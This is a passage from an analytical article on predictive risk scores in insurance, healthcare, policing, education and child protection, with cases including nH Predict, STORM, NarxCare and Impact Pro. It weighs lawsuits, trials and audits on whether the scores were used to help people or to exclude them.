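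GM ended Smart Driver less than two months after the article. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, announced a complaint and a proposed settlement. The FTC alleged that GM had used a misleading enrolment process, had not clearly disclosed that it collected and sold precise location and driving data, and had sold the data without consent. GM settled, so no court has ruled on the allegations.

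The Commission finalized the order in January 2026. For five years, GM may not share the data with consumer reporting agencies, the legal category that includes these brokers. For twenty years, it must get drivers' consent and give them more control over their data, according to CBT News' *FTC bans GM from selling driver data amid privacy violations*.

The order does not restrict pricing by driving behaviour. In its replies to public comments, the FTC said that GM's customers may still send driving data to their own insurers through phone apps or plug-in devices to get discounts. The Commission objected to GM's misrepresentations, and a driver who signs up for a discount knows that her insurer will judge her driving. But sharing may not stay entirely voluntary. If careful drivers take the discounts, the drivers who decline to share will be riskier on average, and insurers will have reason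 to raise their prices.

### nH Predict and the end of a nursing home stay

naviHealth manages what happens to patients in private Medicare plans after they leave hospital. UnitedHealth Group, which also owns the vendor of Impact Pro, bought it in 2020 and renamed it Home & Community Care in 2024. Its software, nH Predict, compares a patient with a database of about six million earlier ones. The company describes it as a tool to help patients and their carers plan ahead.

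UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) lists the tool's estimates, including how much function a patient is likely to regain in a nursing home, how long the stay will last, how much help they will need afterwards and how likely they are to return to hospital. With a good forecast that a patient will probably go home in two weeks, the family can order a walking frame and arrange home care in time.

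Nursing homes, patients, families and naviHealth's roughly 2,000 care coordinators can all receive the forecast. The coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, deal with patients and also review whether the insurer should keep paying. They are allowed to approve more days but not to refuse them. If they are unsure, they pass the case to one of about 122 doctors, called medical directors, for a decision.

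Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. His insurer, UnitedHealthcare, stopped paying for his nursing home that July, while he was receiving physical therapy. His family lost several appeals and paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died a year later. His estate and that of another patient sued in November 2023. They claimed that the AI tool nH Predict had in effect decided when payment would stop, overriding the patients' own doctors (Payerchin, *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients' health insurance coverage, lawsuit says*).

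The lawsuit is best known for the claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate, which is the share of appeals that patients won. The plaintiffs say that only about 0.2% of policyholders appealed. At those rates, 10,000 refusals would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Nobody would have examined the other 9,980 refusals, so the true error rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to nearly 100%. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make 90% too high.

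The same two numbers are better evidence of the insurer's incentives. At the rate the Lokken family paid, a week in a nursing home costs about $3,000. If patients overturn only 18 refusals in 10,000, refusing that week costs the insurer an average of $5.40 in reversals, plus the cost of handling appeals. These figures may be unusually low. Across all kinds of care in private Medicare plans, patients appealed about 12% of refusals in 2023 and won more than 80% of those appeals, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026). Even at those rates, insurers eventually paid for the care in only about one refusal in ten.

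UnitedHealth denies the central claim. It says that only doctors refuse cover, that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient, and that they do not rely on nH Predict. But it says the coordinators use the forecast to help choose when to review a patient's case, although each coordinator makes the final choice. The timing matters because an insurer that reviews a patient on day 15 can stop paying from about day 15, while one that waits until day 25 has paid for ten more days. So even if doctors signed every refusal, the forecast could have influenced when patients were considered for refusal. UnitedHealth also says that since May 2023 coordinators have not used the tool for any part of prior authorisation, the approval an insurer gives before care begins. This implies that they used it for this before then.

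Potter, a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry, says that naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the forecast, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. The health news site STAT had obtained the company's documents. For a forecast of 20 days, 1% is about five hours. A forecast based on earlier patients is an average, and many of those patients will have stayed longer for good reasons. If the target worked as reported, it pushed staff to treat the forecast as the date when patients should leave.

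*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, draws on more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. UnitedHealthcare refused 10.9% of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. Its refusal rate for nursing homes in 2022 was nine times its rate in 2019, the year naviHealth began managing this care. A January 2022 presentation described a coordinator using nH Predict to find the best placement for a patient who was still in the hospital.

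This evidence suggests but doesn't establish that nH Predict caused the refusals. The company was automating other parts of the process at the same time. In 2021 it tested another model that sped up reviews and increased refusals. According to the meeting minutes, the increase came from evidence that the original reviewers had missed. The 2020 rate may also have been low because Humana relaxed some of its requirements during the pandemic. The figures cover requests for approval before care begins, whereas Lokken's insurer stopped paying in the middle of a stay. The subcommittee's staff acknowledged that they could not tell whether software or human discretion explained the data, but they found the data troubling either way.

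The same investigation found that a UnitedHealthcare working group met in December 2022 to explore predicting which refusals patients would appeal and which of those appeals would succeed. An insurer could use these predictions to find its own mistakes and pay those claims at once, or to refuse claims from patients who are unlikely to appeal.

CVS tested a model it had built to maximise approvals and found that it threatened profits by approving too many requests that the company thought it should refuse. CVS later used another system to cut spending on nursing homes. It first expected to save about $4 million a year, then raised its estimate to more than $77 million over three years.

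In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them. The claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith survived. UnitedHealth's policy documents said that clinical staff and doctors would make decisions about care, and the remaining question is whether the company kept that promise. The case will probably not determine whether Lokken needed more days in the nursing home.

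On 9 March 2026, a magistrate judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how it developed and used nH Predict, and on any savings it expected when it bought naviHealth (*Order*, 2026). The company did not have to disclose the source code or the data. In September the court let it add a defence under the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that regulators have approved. The defence could reduce what the plaintiffs recover, because they argue that members overpaid for their plans.

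In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them represent all affected members as a class, and set a trial-ready date of December 2027. The court has since moved one deadline and invited the parties to propose changes to others. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, UnitedHealth Group pointed out that no class existed yet and again denied the allegations. Humana, which also hired naviHealth, faces a similar lawsuit.

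### A new user, a new aim, or neither

In two of the cases, the information reached someone with different interests. Insurers got data that GM's drivers could use to help themselves, and the sheriff got records that Pasco's schools could use to help students. Controlling access would have prevented both without changing what the cars recorded or how teachers kept attendance.

Controlling access would have done much less in Chicago, where the police department that promised services also made the arrests. If the plaintiffs are right, the same is true of nH Predict, because the coordinator who helps a family plan for the patient's return home also prepares the review that may end payment. Separating those jobs might help, but the owner would have to choose to do it or be required to. A target such as the one Potter describes can change how employees use a forecast even if the software and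 the people with access to it stay the same.

Two of the systems were never meant mainly to help. Newman was planning to remove students before they had taken the survey, and Pasco's offender list existed to put pressure on the people on it. A better choice of target or tighter access would not have made these systems helpful, because they were working as their owners intended. nH Predict may be a third case. UnitedHealth told the court that Congress wanted private plans to control costs, and documents about the savings it expected from buying naviHealth could show how far cost control was the purpose from the start.

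How quickly the owners stopped after the first damaging report also differed.

| System | First damaging public report | End of the disputed use | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount St. Mary's survey | January 2016 | President resigned, February 2016 | Six weeks |
| GM's Smart Driver | March 2024 | GM ended it that spring | Less than two months |
| Pasco offender list | September 2020 | Sheriff's Office was phasing it out, 2023 | About three years |
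| Chicago list | August 2016 | Programme lapsed, November 2019 | Just over three years |
| nH Predict | March 2023 | Still in use in February 2026 | No end yet |

The university and the carmaker had customers who could go elsewhere, and neither had much money at stake in the system. People in Chicago and Pasco County could not choose another police force. UnitedHealth's members can change plans, but few people choose a Medicare plan by how it handles nursing home stays, and the company's savings are large.

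Five cases are too few to test this explanation, and they are not a fair sample. They are known because something went wrong and somebody found out. A college that uses a survey to offer struggling students a tutor does not make the news, and nobody keeps a list of such colleges. The case reports would look the same whether ten such systems exist, which would make the danger very serious, or 10,000, in which case the five may be rare accidents.

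Case reports may also miss bad outcomes. Leaked emails, a former deputy and internal company documents brought three of these systems to light. An owner whose staff stay loyal may do the same things for years without anyone outside knowing. Some exclusion is also legal, as when a Medicare supplement insurer turns down an applicant with arthritis, so it rarely becomes a scandal.

For the same reason, the features these cases share can't explain why they went wrong. In Emmitsburg and Pasco County, and in GM's cars, people did not know who would use the information or for what. But patients who get a helpful call because of Impact Pro have probably never seen their scores either, so this lack of knowledge may not be a reliable warning sign. Nobody has tracked risk scores from the day their owners started using them, the way life insurers tracked everyone with a given impairment.

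## Field trials: what happened when a score was used to help

If a nurse's help doesn't cut a patient's claims, the insurer loses the money it spent on the nurse, but it would still gain as much as before by dropping the patient. Exclusion is then the only profitable use of the score, so people who want to prevent exclusion have a reason to find out which kinds of help work.

### Camden's frequent patients

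The Camden Coalition, a non-profit organisation in Camden, New Jersey, became well known for seeking out the few patients who accounted for much of the city's hospital spending. After these patients left hospital, a team of nurses, social workers and community health workers visited them at home, sorted out their medicines, went with them to appointments and helped them apply for benefits. The Coalition used a simple rule instead of a statistical model to choose patients, who needed at least two hospital stays in six months, several chronic illnesses and other difficulties.

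In *Health Care Hotspotting* (2020), Amy Finkelstein and colleagues randomly assigned 800 patients to the programme or to usual care. Within 180 days, 62.3% of the patients in the programme were back in hospital, compared with 61.7% of the others. The adjusted difference was 0.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 points lower in the programme group to 7.6 points higher.

Hospital admissions among the programme's patients fell by 38 percentage points between the six months before they enrolled and the six months after, but they fell about as much among patients who got no extra help. Without that comparison group, the programme would have looked very successful.

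Suppose 1,000 people each have a 20% chance of a hospital stay in any six months. About 200 will have one in the first half of the year. If a programme enrols those 200 and does nothing for them, only about 40 will have a stay in the second half, and the programme can report an 80% fall. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Choosing people with Impact Pro probably creates the same false impression of success, because the score gives so much weight to recent crises.

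The Camden result does not prove that care management never works. The confidence interval is compatible with a modest benefit, and these patients were unusually sick and poor. The team could also only coordinate existing services, so it could not find a patient a flat if none were available.

### STORM: a score that requires a review

The Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which provides health care to US military veterans, scores its patients who have an opioid prescription. Its Stratification Tool for Opioid Risk Mitigation (STORM) estimates each patient's chance of an overdose or suicide-related event in the next year, using information such as mental illness, addiction, high doses, earlier overdoses and emergency visits. According to *Protocol for evaluating the nationwide implementation of the VA Stratification Tool*, STORM's dashboard also shows which recommended precautions and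 non-opioid pain treatments the patient has received. The precautions include a naloxone kit, which can reverse an overdose, and a plan for what to do in a suicidal crisis.

In March 2018 the VHA ordered its medical centres to set up multidisciplinary teams to review the care of every patient whom STORM rated "very high" risk. At first this meant patients with a predicted risk above 16.56%, the top 1%. The VHA then lowered the threshold to 6.09%, the top 5%, without changing the model. It randomly chose half of the 140 centres to switch in February 2019, and the rest switched in August. In this design, called a stepped-wedge trial, every site eventually gets the new policy but at a randomly chosen time. Researchers can compare centres that have switched with those that have not, and each centre with its own past. They have to adjust for changes over time, because more of the treated patients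 come from the later months.

In *Effect of a Predictive Analytics-Targeted Program in Patients on Opioids*, Strombotne, Legler and colleagues reported results for 44,042 patients whose scores fell between the two thresholds. The wider mandate had no detectable effect on the main outcome, which was any of nine serious events, such as an overdose, a fall or a suicide attempt, within about four months. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.995 (confidence interval 0.875 to 1.132), where 1 means no difference.

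Deaths appeared to fall under the mandate, with adjusted odds of dying 22% lower (interval 6% to 35%). But the researchers added this outcome after the trial had begun and labelled it exploratory. The raw death rates were almost equal, 6.7% without the mandate and 6.9% with it, so the benefit appears only after adjusting for month, centre and patients' characteristics. This trial design requires some adjustment, but a result that depends on it so heavily is less secure.

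The size of the effect is also puzzling. Only 29.8% of patients under the mandate got a review, compared with 4.2% of the others. A 22% cut in the odds would lower the death rate from 6.7% to about 5.3%. If the reviews caused all of that fall, they must have lowered the risk of death by more than 5 percentage points among the extra patients reviewed, when the average risk was only 6.7%. It is hard to believe that a case review could lower the risk that much while recorded overdoses stayed the same. Either the label also changed how doctors treated patients who never got a formal review, or the estimate is too high. Strombotne and colleagues suggest that patients may have stayed in closer touch with the VHA, and that reviews may have led staff to record more of the adverse events that occurred, which would hide a real fall in those events.

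The published figures for the main outcome appear to contain an error. The share of patients with any event is given as 12.2% in both groups in the text and 11.5% in a table, but the counts in that table work out to 15% and 22%. The separate counts for the nine events add up to about 13% in each group, so the counts behind the 15% and 22% figures probably belong to a different sample.

Researchers have since analysed two other groups of patients from the same trial.

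| Patients | Number | Deaths under the wider mandate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All between the two thresholds | 44,042 | Odds 22% lower | 6% to 35% lower |
| On long-term opioids | 10,685 | 3.3 percentage points lower | 1.0 to 5.6 points lower |
| Newly diagnosed with opioid addiction | 28,251 | Odds 74% higher | 6% to 187% higher |

The second row comes from *Impact of Mandated Case Review Policy on Opioid Discontinuation and Mortality* (Li, Barr and colleagues, 2023), which also found that the mandate made long-term patients 11 percentage points less likely to have their opioids stopped, in a group where 29% had them stopped. One would expect the opposite if doctors had read the score as a reason to refuse a prescription. Stopping suddenly can cause withdrawal, depression and suicidal thoughts, so this may partly explain why fewer of these patients died.

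In the third row, patients newly diagnosed with addiction were more likely to die within 90 days at centres under the wider mandate. The increase was largest among those who had an opioid prescription before the diagnosis but not after it. Their odds of dying were nearly six times as high as those of similar patients at centres not yet under the mandate, with an uncertainty interval of about two to nearly nineteen times. Darius Rastegar, a physician who commented on the study, suggested that doctors may have withdrawn opioids too quickly, or that there was too little treatment for the addiction. This group also includes people whom STORM never flagged, and the researchers looked at the withdrawn prescriptions after the fact, so the finding is less reliable than a planned comparison. Still, a programme meant to help people could plausibly harm them in this way.

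### NarxCare: a similar score at the pharmacy

NarxCare, a commercial system from Bamboo Health, also predicts harm from opioids. Nearly every American state keeps a database of prescriptions for controlled drugs, and NarxCare turns these records into scores for doctors and pharmacists. Its Overdose Risk Score runs from 0 to 999 and estimates a patient's risk of dying from an accidental overdose. Three Narx Scores summarise the patient's use of narcotics, sedatives and stimulants.

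*The Rise of Clinical Decision Support Algorithms in Pain Management 2009–2024* reports that 52 of the 54 state and territorial monitoring programmes use it, while other researchers report 44 programmes or "over 20 states". Some may be counting programmes that use the company's database software, and others those that use the scores.

STORM and NarxCare are the most similar pair of predictions with different uses. McElfresh, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared the two in *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms* and found that nobody had tested NarxCare's effect on patients. They also found that Bamboo Health, which makes NarxCare, says in its marketing that the Overdose Risk Score only raises awareness and is no basis for clinical decisions, but its user guides recommend specific actions for different ranges of the score.

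Patients report that some clinicians treat a high score as a reason to refuse care. Elizabeth Amirault, who has a degenerative disc disease and damaged bones, went to a hospital in Fort Wayne, Indiana, with severe pain in August 2022. She recalls a nurse practitioner telling her, "Your Narx Score is so high, I can't give you any narcotics." KFF Health News' *Artificial Intelligence May Influence Whether You Can Get Pain Medication* tells her story and reports a warning from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that some practices had dismissed patients because of prescription data. A report in the AI Incident Database describes another woman, Kathryn, whose medical practice dropped her after a high score. The only other clinician she saw was a psychiatrist, who had prescribed a sedative for post-traumatic stress.

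Bamboo Health says that its tools should never replace a physician's decision, but doctors who fear a raid over their prescribing gain protection by turning flagged patients away. In 2016 police and federal agents raided the office of Lesly Pompy, a pain specialist in Michigan, over his prescribing. He lost his licence and faced criminal charges, but a jury later acquitted him of every charge. Pompy believes that data systems played a part in the case. In the payoff model, k, which is what the decision-maker loses by excluding someone, is negative for doctors with this fear.

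Some of these refusals may result from false alarms. Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring*, rebuilt NarxCare's model from Bamboo Health's documentation, using prescription records from California and claims from a national insurance database. Bamboo Health reports a precision of 0.75, meaning that three-quarters of the people the model flags are cases. The rebuilt models had precisions between 0.01 and 0.32.

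This comparison is unfair to NarxCare in one respect, because the rebuilt models predicted addiction treatment or recorded opioid harms instead of overdose deaths. But Bamboo Health's own figure may overstate the model's precision. The company trained it on about 5,000 overdose deaths and 500,000 other patients, or one death for every 100 survivors. If the 0.75 comes from a sample with that mix, and the true rate among patients is one death in 1,000, the same model would have a precision of only about 23%, meaning more than three in four flags would be false alarms.

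Both systems predict overdose or something close to it, so they probably lead to such different treatment because of what the person reading the score can do next. A VHA doctor sees a list of things to offer the patient, has colleagues whom the VHA has told to review the case, and works for an organisation that will still be treating the patient next year. A pharmacist looking at a NarxCare score can add a naloxone kit, but otherwise has to fill the prescription or refuse it.

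The evidence on the two systems is unequal, though. STORM has been tested in a randomised trial, run largely by VHA researchers on their own employer's system, while the case against NarxCare consists mostly of complaints. Nobody has counted the refusals or worked out how many of them prevented an overdose. Several of McElfresh's co-authors work for the department that built STORM, but they report its faults, including worse predictions for veterans who are older, female or not white.

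A test outside the VHA is under way. *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges* (Gellad, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the protocol for a randomised trial that will give primary care clinicians machine-learned predictions of overdose, along with prompts in the patient's record.

### Jobs and therapy for men at risk of being shot

The Chicago police list gave officers names but little guidance on how to help the people on it. Researchers there later asked whether a forecast of shootings could direct social services instead. In *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It* (2022), Sara Heller and colleagues trained a model on police records of almost 644,000 people to predict whether each would be shot in the next 18 months, not whether police would arrest them.

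Of the 500 people with the highest predicted risk, 13%, or about 65, were shot within 18 months, 130 times the rate for the average Chicagoan. Heller and colleagues calculated that a programme able to halve this risk would be worth up to $123,500 per person. It would prevent about 32 shootings among the 500, which works out to about $1.9 million per shooting prevented.

The forecast isn't evidence that any such programme exists. The best evidence comes from the Rapid Employment and Development Initiative (READI), which offered men in Chicago an 18-month job and cognitive behavioural therapy, counselling that teaches people to notice and change their habits of thought. Monica Bhatt and colleagues evaluated it in *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence* (2024), randomly assigning 2,456 men to an offer of a place or to a control group. An algorithm picked some of the men from police records,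 outreach workers who knew the neighbourhoods recommended others, and the rest were leaving jail or prison.

The men were in as much danger as the forecasts implied. Over the next 20 months, there were 11 shootings or killings of participants for every 100 men in the control group. READI was a supportive use of the forecasts in the sense that men could say no, and 45% of those offered a place never started.

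The main outcome, an index of three kinds of serious violence, did not change significantly. Arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 65% among participants, but after the researchers adjusted for testing several outcomes, the drop could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.13). Because shootings are so costly to society, the researchers still estimated savings of between $182,000 and $916,000 per participant.

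Among men whom outreach workers had recommended, arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 79%, and the number of times participants were shot or killed fell by 43%. Both results remained significant after adjustment for multiple tests, and the researchers had planned to analyze this group before they saw the data. The groups from the other two sources showed no comparable improvement.

One explanation is that the algorithm could measure danger but not readiness to change. An outreach worker who has known a man for years may be able to tell whether he would turn up for work on Monday. If so, the outreach workers were estimating d, the effect of help, while the algorithm estimated e, the expected harm. The decline was concentrated among the recommended men whom the algorithm rated as higher risk, so combining outreach workers' recommendations with the algorithm's ratings may work best. Another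 possibility is that men responded better to an offer from someone they trusted, in which case a better algorithm would not help.

As with the police list, arrests are weaker evidence than shootings, so the 43% fall in victimisation is the more persuasive result. But it comes from one of three subgroups, and the trial's main outcome did not change, so a repeat trial would be more useful than further analysis of this one.

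### Universities, schools and the choice of whom to help

Georgia State University in Atlanta, unlike Mount St. Mary's, used student data to keep people enrolled. MAAPS, a six-year randomised trial of data-driven advising at the university, gave students extra attention from an adviser who followed their progress and contacted them when it slipped. Liu and colleagues report that the advising raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points, a statistically significant increase.

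The trial covered eleven universities, including Georgia State, and about 10,000 students who were from low-income families or the first in their families to attend college. Earlier reports found no clear benefit across the eleven universities combined. If each university enrolled about the same number, Georgia State had roughly 900 students in the trial, and the margin of error on its 7-point result would be about 6.5 points either way. Picking the most successful of eleven sites also tends to exaggerate the effect. But Georgia State had years of practice in this kind of advising, which may be why it succeeded where others did not.

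The result is also better evidence about advisers than about prediction, because students in Georgia State's comparison group kept the university's ordinary advising, which already used predictive alerts. The trial measured the value of more adviser time for students the university was already scoring.

In Wisconsin, by contrast, the score is accurate but there is little evidence that using it helps pupils. The state's Dropout Early Warning System predicts which public school pupils will fail to graduate. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023), Juan Perdomo and colleagues studied nearly a decade of its records. They compared pupils whose scores fell just on either side of the threshold for a warning. These pupils are almost identical, so a difference in graduation rates would suggest that the warning helped. They found that the system sorted pupils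 accurately by risk and may have raised graduation by a few per cent, but they could not rule out that it had no effect.

The warning identifies pupils at risk but doesn't pay for tutors. A study of this kind therefore can't distinguish schools that tried to help and failed from schools that did nothing.

Perdomo and colleagues also questioned whether Wisconsin needed scores for individual pupils. Dropping out was so concentrated in certain schools and districts that the state could direct help just as efficiently by choosing schools. Choosing schools matters for exclusion too, because giving extra tutors to a whole school creates no list of children for a sheriff to request. But the approach works only where risk is concentrated in certain places. It would be much less useful for finding the one patient in a clinic who has stopped taking his heart drugs.

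Even an accurate individual score can choose the wrong people to help. Susan Athey, Niall Keleher and Jann Spiess tested this in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, a field experiment with more than 53,000 college students that used messages to encourage students to renew their financial aid applications before a deadline. In one year, 37% of students filed early without a message, and sending one to everyone raised that share by 6.4 percentage points.

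The economists then asked which students to message if they could reach only half. Messaging students with a middling chance of renewing worked best, because a message could still change their decision. The students most likely to renew needed no reminder. Common practice is to start with the people most at risk, here the students least likely to renew, but that was a poor choice because many of them were hard to persuade.

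The economists' preferred rule achieved about 75% of the total benefit by messaging half the students, while choosing half at random would have achieved only 50%. This works out at an average gain of 9.6 points per student from messaging the chosen half and 3.2 points from messaging the other half. Messages are cheap, so in practice a college would send them to everyone. Choosing whom to help matters more when help is expensive, as with a nurse or an 18-month job.

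A rule that maximises the average gain would give nothing to the people at highest risk. The health plans that left out patients with addictions assumed that those patients could not be helped, whereas Athey and her colleagues measured the benefit by experiment. But they tested only one kind of help, and students who ignore a text message might respond to a phone call.

Knowing who would benefit doesn't help clients if staff ignore the advice. In an earlier Swiss pilot, researchers randomly gave some caseworkers at job centres a tool that suggested the training programme likely to help each client most. The caseworkers largely disregarded it, according to Liu and colleagues.

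### Does a child-protection investigation count as help?

Child-protection agencies use scores to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, and how thoroughly. A screener who "screens in" a report sends someone to the family's home. That visit may be the most important help a child in danger ever receives, but the parents can't decline it, and it can end with the loss of their child.

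For them the visit is an exclusionary use of the score, even when the agency acts for the child's benefit. Whether it also helps the child depends on whether children end up safer. That is hard to measure, because most of the available outcomes, such as confirmed maltreatment and removal from home, are the agency's own decisions.

Eiermann (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children*, analysed 1,028,074 reports from 121 counties in eight states that adopted scoring tools for use during investigations. In 116 of these counties the tool was Eckerd Rapid Safety Feedback, which flags a child if it estimates a more than 50% chance of another confirmed case within 12 months. The flag prompts a closer look at the file and a second opinion from a supervisor. Eiermann matched children investigated after a county adopted its tool with similar children investigated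 there before.

The share of investigations that confirmed maltreatment fell by 0.8 percentage points, from about 20%. It fell by 0.8 points for Black children and 1.2 points for Hispanic children, while the change for white children was not significant. But it rose by 2.1 points for the tenth of children at highest risk. These children were 2.2 times as likely as the lowest-risk tenth to come from families on public assistance.

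The tools also didn't reduce repeat cases, which was one of their main aims. The chance of another confirmation within a year rose by 1.3 percentage points, but Eiermann warns against attributing this increase to the tools. More confirmations among high-risk children could mean that caseworkers found abuse they would otherwise have missed, or that a high score made them more inclined to see abuse in ambiguous evidence, and the data can't show which.

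The study is large, but it compares the same counties before and after they adopted a tool, with no comparison group of counties that never adopted one, so any other change at the same time could have affected the result. Eiermann also had to estimate the risk scores himself because the real ones were proprietary. His estimates for the ten risk groups average a rise of about 0.3 points, while his overall estimate is a fall of 0.8. He matched each group separately, so the figures need not agree exactly, but their opposite directions are a reason for caution about such a small effect.

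A software limitation in a large county in the western United States seemed to create something closer to an experiment. Teams of caseworkers met in the morning and afternoon to screen reports about children. From December 2021 they had a tool that predicted, on a scale from 1 to 20, how likely the agency was to remove the child from home within two years, but only the morning teams could see the score. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) used this difference to estimate the tool's effect, drawing on about 130,000 records of children named in reports between 2020 and 2023.

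They conclude that the tool made teams somewhat less likely to screen in low-risk reports, and more likely to send low-risk families to an informal assessment instead of a formal investigation. The second change matters to parents because a formal investigation that confirms abuse usually puts them on a state register, which can bar them from some jobs, whereas the informal track requires no finding against anyone. The effects were small and faded over time, even as teams consulted the score more often.

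This evidence is weaker than it first appears. Haim and Vaithianathan describe a difference-in-differences design, which would compare the change over time in morning sessions with the change in afternoon sessions. But they acknowledge that they could not use it, because unreliable timestamps kept them from telling morning from afternoon sessions before the tool arrived. After it arrived, morning teams screened in 48% of reports and afternoon teams 37%. Without earlier data, it is unclear how much of that gap already existed. The types of reports also differed between the sessions.

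Within 75 days, 0.36% of children had been removed from home where teams had consulted the tool, compared with 0.13% where they had not. These were only about 16 and 10 children, respectively. Teams chose when to look at the score, and they may have looked more often when a case worried them. Vaithianathan also helped design a similar tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, so she is not a disinterested evaluator, although the paper reports results that are not very favorable to the tool.

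The most encouraging result comes from a randomised trial by Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills, which Haim and Vaithianathan summarise. Giving screeners access to a predictive tool in a similar setting reduced hospital-recorded injuries to children and narrowed racial and economic gaps in how often the agency intervened. Hospital records are a better test than confirmations or removals because the agency doesn't decide which injuries hospitals record. If other agencies can repeat the result, they will have a good argument for using such scores to help children. Parents of a child flagged by mistake would still have no right to refuse the visit.

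## Audits: how the choice of what to predict steers the use

Child-protection agencies record which cases they confirm and which children they remove, but nobody records harm itself. Builders of other scores also rarely have data on what they want to predict, so they train the model on something close to it, and help goes to the people who score high on that substitute.

### Cost in place of illness

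Some American hospitals use commercial software to score all their patients and choose some for care management. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) audited one such product at a large teaching hospital, using the scores and records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. Their paper, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, does not name the product, but reporters soon identified it as Impact Pro, which Optum also sells for underwriting.

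The hospital automatically considered patients for extra help if their scores were in the top 3%. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to be considered automatically.

The software did not use race as an input, and it predicted next year's medical costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But Black patients' medical costs were about $1,800 a year lower than those of white patients with the same number of conditions, largely because Black patients had less access to care. Suppose the cutoff for the top 3% is a predicted cost of $15,000. A white patient with a predicted cost of $15,500 gets in, but an equally ill Black patient with a predicted cost of $13,700 does not.

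To measure the gap, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. This raised the share of Black patients in the top group from 17.7% to 46.5%. Changing the target had a smaller effect. When the researchers trained two models on the same data, Black patients made up 14.1% of the top group for the model that predicted cost and 26.7% for the model that predicted active chronic conditions. The two exercises are not strictly comparable, but the gain may have been smaller partly because patients who rarely see a doctor also have fewer recorded illnesses.

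Optum, the model's maker, repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found the same pattern. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Optum and the researchers tried an index that combined predictions of illness and cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Optum publicly responded that its model predicted cost accurately, as intended, and that hospitals should use the score alongside other information.

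Optum was right about the model's accuracy. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, a 2026 paper on the ethics of health data, points out that conventional validation would have passed the model despite the problem, because cost is a reliable measure of how much care people use.

In 2021 Obermeyer and several colleagues published a playbook for organisations that want to audit their own scores. The organisation writes down what it would ideally predict, compares that with what the model does predict, and tests whether people from different groups with the same score have the same level of the ideal outcome. The result depends on what the owner says the score is for. Impact Pro failed when the ideal outcome was need, as it is for a care manager, but it would pass for an underwriter, whose ideal outcome is cost. In underwriting, the error would even favour Black customers,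 since a lower predicted cost means a lower price.

### Missed appointments

Many clinics forecast which patients will miss their appointments. A receptionist can respond by phoning the patient or arranging a ride, or by booking a second patient into the same slot. Double-booking keeps the doctor busy, but if both patients turn up, one has to wait. If two patients who each have a 40% chance of missing share a 20-minute slot, there is a 36% chance that both will come. Patients with a low predicted chance of missing get a slot to themselves.

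Michele Samorani and colleagues examined overbooking in *Overbooked and Overlooked*, using data from a large specialty clinic where Black patients missed more appointments than others. Scheduling software minimises a weighted sum of patients' waiting time and the doctor's idle time and overtime by double-booking the patients most likely to miss. As a result, Black patients who came to their appointments waited about 30% longer than other patients. A long wait may also make someone less willing to come next time, which would make the forecast look right.

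Samorani and colleagues kept the same forecast but changed what the software minimised, from the waiting time of all patients to that of whichever racial group would wait longest. The racial gap disappeared at almost no extra cost to the clinic. But the software needs data on each patient's race, which a clinic may be reluctant to use in scheduling.

There is also some evidence for the supportive use. At the MetroHealth System in Cleveland, Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues randomly assigned patients at high predicted risk of missing an appointment to get a phone call from staff or only the usual reminders. They reported in 2023 that about 33% of the patients in the phone-call group missed their appointments, compared with 36% of the others. Among Black patients, the figures were about 36% and 42%.

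Offering free rides made almost no difference to missed appointments in a 2018 trial by Krisda Chaiyachati and colleagues. The trial took place in Philadelphia among patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. About 36.5% of patients offered a ride missed their appointments, compared with 36.7% of patients without the offer. The trial did not use a forecast to choose who got the offer, so rides might still help if a clinic could find the patients who have no other way to get there.

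### Austria's three groups

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, planned to forecast every jobseeker's chance of finding work and sort people into three groups.

| Group | Forecast | Planned support |
|---|---|---|
| High prospects | More than a 66% chance of at least 90 days' work within 7 months | Mostly help with finding vacancies |
| Middle | Everyone else | Training and other costly programmes |
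| Low prospects | Less than a 25% chance of at least 180 days' work within 24 months | Cheaper counselling, mostly from outside organisations |

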